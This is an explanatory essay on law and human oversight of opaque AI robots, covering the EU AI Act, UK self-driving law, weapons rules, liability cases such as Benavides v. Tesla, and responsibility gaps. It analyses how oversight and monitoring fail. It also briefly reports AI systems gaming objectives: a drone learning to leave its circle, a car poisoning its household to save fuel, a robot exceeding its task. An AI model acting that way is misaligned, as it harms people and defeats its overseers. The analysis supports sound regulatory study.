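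Article 14, the main rule on oversight in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This description follows the European Commission's online text, *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. The high-risk category covers AI in certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

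Suppose a surgical robot with a learned controller stitches wounds on its own while a surgeon watches. "As appropriate and proportionate", the manufacturer must enable her to:

- understand the robot's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the robot's output correctly
- decide not to use the robot, or disregard, override or reverse its output
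- intervene, or bring the robot to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The surgeon can understand an opaque robot's limitations if someone has measured them. If the robot places 99% of stitches correctly in dry tissue but only 90% in bleeding tissue, she can take over when there is bleeding, even if she doesn't know why the robot does worse there. But a manufacturer can't warn her about a weakness that nobody has found, and KataGo's users went years without knowing about one.

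The law requires only that the surgeon be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is much easier than resisting it. A manufacturer could perhaps comply by putting a warning in the manual, but a warning alone may do little, since even a training course didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan.

An opaque controller causes the most trouble when the surgeon has to interpret its output. She can see that the needle is moving towards the left edge of the wound, which is enough if interpreting the movement means knowing where the needle is going. If it means knowing why, perhaps nobody can do it. Article 14 realistically takes account of the interpretation tools available, but this could mean that a manufacturer has to provide less for a system that nobody knows how to interpret. Article 13 counters this by requiring enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.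 A strict regulator might conclude from Article 13 that some controllers are too opaque for surgery.

The power to disregard or reverse an output suits decision software better than robots. A radiologist can ignore a flag on a scan without any effect on the patient. When a surgeon supervises a robot, the needle may already have gone through the tissue by the time she disagrees with a stitch. To override the robot before then, she needs an instrument she controls, which the manufacturer can supply. She also needs some reason to think the robot is wrong, and she may not have one if its decisions are opaque.

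A stop button works just as well on an opaque robot as on a transparent one if halting is simple. During surgery it may not be, and the same learned controller might have to work out how to halt safely. The surgeon can then order the robot into a safe state, but she depends on the controller to reach it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires "deployers", the organizations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As a deployer, the hospital would break this rule if it gave the job to someone who wasn't allowed to stop the robot.

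Neither article sets a minimum time for reacting. Article 14 requires a specific number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

### Which robots the Act covers, and when

As of October 2026, no manufacturer has to comply with Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing, among other reasons, delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI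 risks.

Even after these dates, a manufacturer can keep selling a model that doesn't meet the new requirements if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design doesn't change significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining a learned controller would count as a significant change, because the arm and its motors would be the same but the robot might behave quite differently.

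The amendment also removes machinery, which includes most factory and warehouse robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. It moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the Act's product list to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

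The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* shows that Section B also contains the laws on cars, drones, motorcycles, tractors and civil aviation security. The EU has to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules for each of these sectors. Article 14 will therefore apply directly to the surgical robot, but not to a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse arm.

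Some robots may fall outside the high-risk category. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if an outside body has to assess that product before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machine learning that performs a safety function. The amendment defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and its preamble excludes software that merely provides automation or convenience. For example, a warehouse arm might have a learned controller that chooses its movements and a conventional scanner that stops it when someone comes close. The scanner performs the safety function, so the opaque controller may not need outside assessment.

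### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the new AI requirements must be in place. It already has some rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase fits Mulligan's gardening robot, which kept learning after it went on the market, better than it fits a robot arm whose parameters stay fixed once it leaves the factory.

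Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Engineers can enforce the movement space with a programmed limit on where the robot may go, whatever its learned controller does. Enforcing the task is harder, because the gardening robot could break windows without leaving the garden, using much the same movements as for pruning. To prevent this, someone would have to write a rule that distinguishes a bush from a window, and engineers rely on learned models to recognize objects.

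The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about the software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This helps an investigator reconstruct an accident, but it doesn't help an operator while the machine is moving. Finally, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. If the correction is retraining, the experience with KataGo suggests that it may fix one fault but leave close variations of it.

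For self-driving machines, such as robot tractors, the Regulation provides for a supervisor who may work remotely. She may start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, but only if she can see the area where it is moving, directly or on a screen. The machine must alert her to dangerous situations that need her intervention, and it must not work if the supervisory function is off.

These limited controls are consistent with the wine glass calculation, in which a disagreement justified stopping the arm but not steering it. The alerts are a weaker safeguard, because a robot tractor that misclassifies a child as a bush won't send one, and the Regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch the screen continuously.

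### Drivers who don't have to watch

In the UK, by contrast, a car counts as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone in it watching the road, ready to intervene immediately. If a car needs a person to watch, that person is still its driver and is responsible for the driving. The operator in Tempe would have been the driver under this rule.

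The person in the driving seat of an authorized self-driving car can be a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences. She still has duties unrelated to steering and braking, such as making sure the car is insured. If the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand" giving her a period to take over, and her immunity ends when that period expires.

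If the car fails to detect a broken-down lorry and doesn't prompt the user-in-charge to take over, she commits no driving offence by failing to brake, even if she could have seen the lorry. This rule avoids blaming her for an emergency that may leave her only three seconds to react. It also removes a legal incentive to pay attention, so the car has to be safe enough without her.

If the human overseer doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car must cope safely, for instance by stopping. The Act leaves the length of the response period to the rules for each authorized car. Under UN Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in a lane, a car must ordinarily wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting its own emergency procedure. According to one of the reviews summarized by Zhang and colleagues, that is long enough for a distracted driver.

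The Act also sets a higher standard than Millar and Kerr's comparison with the average driver. The UK government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, a group that excludes the drunk and reckless drivers who lower the average.

Much of this system still depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward to spring 2026 pilot schemes for taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver. It aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

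### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The US Department of Defense regulates its own weapons through Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

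"Appropriate" gives the armed forces a lot of latitude. US officials have explained that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person doesn't need manual control. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles, and then no one would approve individual shots. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet formally had the power to decide whether to fire, so the quality of training and information may matter more than the wording about judgement.

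In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended stricter international rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would also ban using autonomous weapons against people and limit other uses of autonomous weapons, including by requiring human supervision with time to intervene.

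The ICRC's demand for explanation concerns a weapon's effects, not the workings of its software, so it does not necessarily rule out black box algorithms. For example, an opaque interceptor might be limited to firing at fast objects over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Its commander may be unable to explain why it targeted one missile before another, but she could still predict and explain the range of damage it might do. If the same software had to find targets in a town, that range would be far wider, and the software's opacity would be a much bigger problem.

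Countries have discussed such rules for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on them to agree on a treaty by 2026. An expert group is due to report to the convention's next review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can easily block an agreement.

### Meaningful human control

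Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without saying what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
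- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and its possible effects, and recognizes that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The Uber car failed to track an obvious moral reason, that a car should avoid hitting people wherever they cross the road. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The operator was supposed to prevent a crash, but the car didn't alert her when it suppressed the brakes. Uber's engineers understood the suppression but weren't in the car. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, someone in the company could have met the condition, because the responsible person doesn't have to be at the controls.

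On this account, a robot can be under meaningful human control even if nobody is able to override it. A person who approves every action without understanding the robot doesn't provide such control. An opaque robot can still be under meaningful human control. Engineers can test tracking from the outside by checking whether a self-driving car responds differently to a child than to a plastic bag. A manager can understand what the car does well and badly without reading its parameters. But it becomes doubtful that both conditions are met if the controller may have a serious weakness that nobody has found.

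Robbins (2021) argues in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that explanations of AI decisions won't secure human control, although others hope they will. One of his reasons is that people who already know which conditions justify a decision don't need AI to make it. This is more persuasive for decisions to detain suspects than for decisions made by robots. People know that a child in the road justifies braking, but engineers still need a learned model to recognize the child.

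Robbins would instead put the system in an "envelope". People would need to know its training data, expected inputs, possible outputs, purpose and operating boundaries, and would use it only within those boundaries. For a robot arm, the envelope might allow it to handle only dry plastic cups on one table, with nobody within reach. The operator then has to notice anything outside the envelope, such as a wet wine glass, which is easier than judging every grip. The Machinery Regulation's "defined task and movement space" is a similar idea.

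Envelopes work less well on public roads, where people cross in unexpected places. Robbins also suggests not letting machines make moral judgements with serious consequences, such as whether to shoot a suspected terrorist. That would exclude many weapons, however well defined their boundaries.

### Adding a person to fix a machine

Critics doubt that oversight rules achieve much even when everyone follows them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to do what they worry an algorithm does badly, and overlook how the machine changes the person's work. In Tempe, Uber added an operator to handle rare emergencies, but her repeated trips along the same route gave her little reason to expect one.

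Price, one of the three co-authors, also wrote *Black-Box Medicine*. The three disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine as one system.

Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide what the human overseer is for. An overseer may be there to correct errors, keep things working in an emergency, slow a process down, take responsibility, or preserve a job. These roles need different arrangements. Under Article 14, an overseer's main role is to prevent harm, which requires information and controls. A company that puts someone in a robot's control room mainly to have a person to hold responsible may see no need to provide either.

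Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can do harm by making governments feel safe in using flawed algorithms and by letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

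Green writes about decision software in government, and the evidence is mixed even there, since the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did better than most of the bail judges. A robot operator who only has to stop the robot may also have a simpler task than either group. Green's demand for evidence still makes sense for robots. A manufacturer who claims that operators can stop an arm in time should be able to show that operators have done it.

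Jones supports her criticism of lawmakers with historical examples. In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers so that workers would no longer have to join carriages by hand. In 1894, one in 428 railway employees died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. These numbers cover railway workers in general, so heavier traffic or better reporting may explain some of the increase. Injuries and deaths fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940, after the government introduced accident reports, inspections and company safety programmes.

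Red-light cameras are a closer parallel to robots. Fewer drivers ran red lights after the cameras were installed, but Jones cites evidence that many junctions became more dangerous because drivers braked differently and were hit from behind. A self-driving car that brakes hard for every plastic bag could have a similar effect, even if each stop looks cautious.

A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by a computer. Jones thinks bringing a person into the decision did little to protect anyone from human or machine errors. She proposes that lawmakers take account of how engineers design automation and how people use it in practice. One of her seven principles is an inventory of what is predictable and unpredictable about a system. For an opaque robot, the inventory might record that it handles dry cups reliably but that nobody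 has tested it on cracked ones. This would help an operator decide when to override the robot.

### Five conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer an answer to these criticisms. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and it lists three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening in it. The crash in Tempe shows what can happen when several of them are missing:

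| Condition | What it means | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The overseer can get the right information in time | Herzberg was in plain view for a few seconds, but the car gave no warning that it was holding back the brakes |
| Detection | The overseer notices it | The operator was looking down, and Uber rarely checked for this |
| Interpretation | The overseer understands what it means | Even an attentive operator might not have known whether the car was about to brake |
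| Capability | The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | She could take over, but Uber expected intervention only when a collision was imminent |
| Feasibility | An effective intervention is available | An attentive operator had two to four seconds, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off |

Opacity mainly affects what information human overseers have and how well they can interpret it. But an explanation of the controller would not have helped an operator who was watching television. A law that requires only explanations, or only a stop button, leaves most of the conditions for effective override unmet.

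Article 14 covers many of the same points, and the rule on deployers adds requirements for training and authority. For robots, Article 14's main omission is how much time the operator has to intervene. The surgeon might have an accurate manual, a clear screen and a working stop button, but only half a second between the first sign of trouble and the damage. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a robot. A rule requiring the manufacturer to state how much time the operator will have, and to show that it is enough, would leave less room for dispute.

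Adding overseers does not guarantee success. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring software, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A second operator in the Uber car might have watched the road while her colleague used the tablet, but Uber would have had to make clear that watching the road was her job.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They acknowledge that checking compliance with a legal requirement is difficult, partly because the criteria are hard to turn into tests. For a robot arm, a regulator could hide staged failures in ordinary work. If ten operators each worked for 100 hours and each faced two staged failures, the regulator would have 20 chances to see whether an operator stopped the arm in time. A test with a failure every ten minutes would be cheaper,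 but it would probably overstate how well operators perform in ordinary work, because they would be expecting failures.

If operators fail such a test, a better screen or a slower robot may help. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI components interact, and that developers may have to build guardrails into these systems before anyone uses them. They leave open what the law should do when no form of oversight works. The UK's solution for self-driving cars is to authorize them only if they are safe without relying on the person in the driving seat to notice danger.

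## Who answers for harm that no operator could prevent

Even a car that regulators authorize as safe without a watchful driver will occasionally hit a pedestrian. If the person in the driving seat had no duty to watch the road, the injured pedestrian must seek compensation from someone else, and perhaps blame someone else too.

Mulligan distinguishes compensating victims from giving them satisfaction, which means restoring their standing in relation to the wrongdoer. She imagines a society in which a charity or government office quickly pays everyone injured by a car, and the driver faces no consequences, not even higher insurance premiums. The victim gets at least as much money as a court would have awarded but may still feel that something is missing. An apology can provide satisfaction, and so can a judgment that awards only a token sum. When a robot does the damage, lawmakers can decide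 whether the manufacturer, programmer, seller or insurer pays, but they can't decide whose payment will satisfy the victim.

### An argument that the robot caused the harm

Mulligan thinks victims look for satisfaction from whatever appears to have caused their suffering, so it matters to her what did. Her argument about the gardening robot that broke windows has these steps:

1. The behaviour was rare, since the other robots of the same kind kept pruning.
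2. Nobody can explain it, even afterwards.
3. The robot's own experiences came between the makers' work and the damage.
4. So the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the damage and did not proximately cause it.
5. The robot proximately caused it.
6. So anger at the robot rests on no mistake about the cause.

A "but-for" cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. Harm done by a robot has many such causes, including the decision to build it. A proximate cause is one that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. This often depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. Mulligan accepts that the makers' work was a but-for cause. She also accepts that the law may make them pay for harm they didn't proximately cause, so her argument doesn't imply that the victim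 should go without compensation.

### Rare, unexplained and learned after sale

A failure that is rare for one robot can be almost certain across a manufacturer's whole fleet. Suppose a company sells 100,000 gardening robots, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of cutting something other than a plant. An owner will probably never see this happen, but the company should expect about two cases a year. It can't predict which robots will go wrong or what they will damage.

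*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is mostly about software that advises people, but what it says about foreseeability applies to robots too. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the exact chain of events. A court may therefore find a harm foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the robot's particular decision. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have chosen. The move was unpredictable, but the program was still playing Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense.

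A gardening robot that cuts the wrong thing is closer to the strange move than to the bomb threat. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Anyone can foresee that a learning machine with shears might damage property near the plants, but perhaps not that it would stop pruning and start breaking glass.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo gives an example that suits Mulligan's argument better. A hybrid car learns that it saves fuel by starting the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine in the garage overnight and poisons the household with carbon monoxide. Its designers had expected crashes but had not foreseen this kind of harm. Selbst considers such cases unrealistic as long as each AI system has one narrow purpose, but expects them to matter more if systems become more general. Some robots have since become more general, and a controller that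 can fold laundry, load an air fryer and open the fridge can do harm in more ways than one that only prunes. But Selbst also notes that if people know a machine might do anything, a court may count more of what it does as foreseeable.

Foreseeability depends on what a robot's makers could have expected beforehand, so it matters less that nobody can explain the damage afterwards. Courts also sometimes infer negligence without knowing how an accident happened. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show what had gone wrong inside. This principle, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), applied because barrels don't normally fall on people unless someone has been careless.

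Mulligan grants that the same instinct applies when many similar devices make the same error. If a dozen gardening robots broke windows, unusual inputs would be a poor explanation, and people would suspect the design. They might still be wrong to call it negligent, since KataGo's users missed its weakness with rings of stones for years. When only one robot errs, the victim has less evidence of negligence, because a learning robot can go wrong even if everyone took care.

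The robot's experiences don't clearly free its makers from liability either. A later event usually relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if it was sufficiently unexpected, and a company that sells a learning robot expects it to learn from experience. The makers would have a much better defence if a neighbour had secretly trained the robot to attack windows than if the robot had only seen its own reflection.

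The makers also chose to sell a robot whose later behaviour they could not explain. They could have stopped it from learning after the sale, or programmed it to keep its shears a metre away from buildings. In *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) consider whether merely exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot could count as criminal negligence. They think treating it that way might be reasonable when such robots first go on sale. In the long run, they would prefer strict licensing of self-learning robots and compensation that doesn't require proof of negligence.

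An injury can have several proximate causes, so showing that the robot was one of them does not clear its makers.

### Dogs and their keepers

Mulligan compares anger at a robot to being upset with a dog for biting the mailman. The dog caused the bite, but in many US states its owner has to pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, liable without proof of carelessness. The comparison therefore supports blaming the robot while making someone else pay.

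When a robot causes harm that its operator could not prevent, the responsible party could be the owner or the manufacturer. A dog breeder has little influence over a dog once it is sold, whereas a robot's manufacturer chose the training data and may keep updating the controller for years. If an update suddenly changes the robot's behavior, the manufacturer has more control over that behavior than the owner does.

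Mulligan also looks to older law for ways to satisfy victims. Under the English law of deodands, an object or animal that had killed someone was forfeit to the Crown, though in practice owners usually paid its value instead. Under noxal surrender, an early medieval practice, the object or animal went directly to the victim or the family. She thinks receiving the robot would be the most satisfying outcome for someone it had wronged, who might then take it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat.

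Whether punishing a robot would help the people it harmed is a question for psychologists. Mulligan cites a study in which revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer recognized why they were suffering. A robot may be unable to show this recognition in a way that people appreciate, so she suggests that an authority or the public should formally recognize the wrong. She also cites research suggesting that revenge can prolong bad feelings because it keeps people thinking about the person they punished. Both findings concern revenge on people. It would be wise to copy the robot's memory before the punishment, since it may be the only record of what led to the harm.

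Step 6 is right in a narrow sense, because someone angry with the robot can be right about what broke the window. But anger at a person usually includes the thought that they ought to have acted differently. Mulligan replies that philosophers have never settled what free will is. In her view, a robot is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, which deserves neither good nor bad treatment, and neither possibility is a reason to spare it. This defends smashing the robot better than it defends blaming it. If the robot is like a rock, a victim who blames it is mistaken in thinking it deserves blame. She may also have less anger left for the company, which can change the other 99,999 robots.

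### What a court can expect of an operator

A person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care, and courts don't hold her liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. So it is sometimes true that nobody can fairly blame the operator for not overriding the robot, which is the last step of the argument for leaving it alone. Selbst worries about what happens to the victim in such cases.

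Some medical software finds patterns that no doctor could recognize, so a doctor may be unable to tell its mistakes from its correct findings, however careful she is. If it was reasonable to use the software at all, a court has to hold her liable for all of its errors or for none, and Selbst doubts that courts will hold doctors liable for all of them. The software may harm fewer patients than doctors did without it, but those it does harm may have nobody to sue for negligence.

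More readable software would solve part of the problem. Selbst describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because they noticed their symptoms early and got emergency treatment. A doctor who can see this link in the model may be negligent if she relies on it. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, she wouldn't know whether to believe it. Doctors may also learn from experience, as staff in one hospital system did with software for detecting sepsis. But secrecy and rapid changes in the software could keep courts from determining what reasonable care requires.

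Selbst thinks people can oversee a self-driving car more easily than such software, because the car has to recognize things that people also recognize, such as dogs, buses and crosswalks. The car's supervisor is more likely to be limited by attention and reaction time. He reports that some carmakers planned to skip self-driving cars that need a human to take over when they get into trouble, because people are so bad at taking over.

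Reasonable care also covers what an operator does before the emergency. An operator who can't prevent a crash in the last two seconds may have been able to prevent it ten minutes earlier by putting her phone away or not using the car in snow. Being unable to override a robot in time therefore doesn't always clear her of blame.

Adding a human operator can also shift the blame for a machine's mistake onto that person. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes engineers training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside, so it learned that leaving was a good way to reach the centre. Selbst imagines the same software giving instructions to a person with a joystick. If she followed an instruction to leave the circle and someone got hurt, people would reasonably blame her, since the instruction made no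 sense.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take unreasonable blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

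One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the blame. A robot's operator could face the same problem if her screen shows "stop command sent" while the arm is still moving.

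Selbst fears that the operator will escape liability and leave the victim without compensation, while Elish fears that the operator will take the blame for other people's decisions. Both can happen after the same accident, because the public may blame an operator whom a court would not order to pay. In Tempe, for example, only the operator faced criminal charges.

The term "moral crumple zone" best fits a blamed operator when a careful operator with the same information and time would also have failed to prevent the harm. If a careful operator would have prevented it, the real operator deserves some of the blame. The designers may deserve some too if they could have predicted that people would stop paying attention.

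### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame this way in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on a rural road in Key Largo. He had pressed the accelerator to go at 100 km/h, above Autopilot's limit for that road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

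The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at that speed gave him about 11 seconds. He knew that driving safely was his job, but he testified that he also expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

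McGee had owned the car for three months, during which it recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this because under Florida law an injury can have more than one proximate cause, and none has to be the main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that letting them use it on roads it wasn't designed for was unreasonably dangerous. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims. She allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers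 to proceed, partly because the risks may have been hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

The victims' side also had to deal with opacity. Their expert could not determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently, and they said the complex algorithms governing the two systems made their relationship opaque. But they could make much of their case without resolving that question. Their complaint that Autopilot could be used on unsuitable roads and didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive is easy to understand. They also argued that Cadillac already sold a system that drivers could not use outside the conditions it was designed for.

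The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla was to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

Being bystanders helped the victims' case against Tesla. Marquette Law School points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing from the company. In an earlier case over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

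Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Business groups supporting Tesla object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*).

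Even if the verdict survives, it offers little guidance on blameless operators, because McGee had 11 seconds and wasn't looking. It does suggest that a manufacturer can't count on escaping liability by blaming a driver whose carelessness it could have predicted.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

A robot may kill someone even though its operator was attentive and its manufacturer tested it thoroughly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the things a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what the machine will learn to do. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they cause.

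In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose one deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the commander could not control its choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes using these weapons would be unethical.

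Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding reasons, criticizing attitudes and imposing sanctions, and that one may be appropriate when another is not. A manufacturer that isn't to blame for an accident can still explain how it tested the robot, apologize and repair the fault. Tigard thinks some of these practices could even extend to the robot itself.

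Matthias's argument is most convincing about blame for a particular accident, and Tigard's about what people still owe each other afterward. A drug company may not be to blame for one patient's rare reaction, but it should have warned doctors and should keep track of further cases. The same goes for a company whose robot has a small, unexplained failure rate. In Sparrow's example, the commander chose to send an unpredictable weapon where people might surrender to it, even if she did not choose the target.

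Responsibility can also be hard to assign within a company. Gless and Whalen-Bridge describe a proposal by Thomas Weigend to hold corporations criminally responsible for harm done by robots, on grounds similar to those used for employees' crimes. Weigend would limit this to cases in which someone acting for the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. The proposal would help when many employees each contributed to a mistake, but not when all of them were careful.

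### Punishing the robot

Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, argues that a robot itself should sometimes be held criminally liable. The robot would have to be able to make moral decisions, act on its reasons for them and communicate those reasons. Calling such a robot a criminal could express society's condemnation and ease the victim's emotional harm. Hu insists that the robot's manufacturers, trainers and owners would remain liable for their own crimes, and suggests that proceedings against the robot might help identify the people at fault.

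Current robots don't seem to meet these conditions. Some can write out reasons, but experiments show that their movements don't always follow from what they write. Mulligan requires less of the robot, because her case for taking revenge on it depends on the benefit to the victim, not on the robot's moral capacity.

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose making robots legal persons. They warn that people could use such robots to avoid liability. For example, a company might register a delivery robot as a legal person with €10,000 in its account. If the robot caused an injury costing €500,000, the victim could win her case but collect only that amount from the robot. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but lawmakers can require the owner to buy it without making the robot a person. The concern about avoiding liability is weaker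 against Hu, who wants people to remain liable as well.

Punishment is also unlikely to deter a robot. Courts rely on most people not wanting to go to jail, but Lemley and Casey point out that robots respond to a penalty only if someone builds it into their algorithms. If a judge orders a robot to stop breaking windows, someone also has to translate the order into code. That person may not know what to change if nobody knows why the robot breaks windows.

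Lemley and Casey therefore suggest relying less on moral guilt and more on compensation without fault. They also raise the possibility of a "robot death penalty" and note that people have already taken some misbehaving robots offline permanently. Destroying the gardening robot would work if it alone had learned to break windows, but not if thousands of robots shared the same controller, because the others would still have the flaw.

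### Compensation without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Suppose the two accidents a year among the 100,000 gardening robots cost €50,000 each. The manufacturer could cover them by adding €1 a year to the cost of each robot, and victims would not have to explain in court how the robot's neural network works. The manufacturer would also have a reason to look for the fault.

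The main disadvantage of strict liability is that a manufacturer pays for the accidents its robots cause but earns nothing directly for those they prevent. This could delay a robot that is safer than the people it would replace. Mulligan notes that lawmakers who want to encourage innovation could cap damages or grant immunity for some accidents, though victims would then bear more of the cost.

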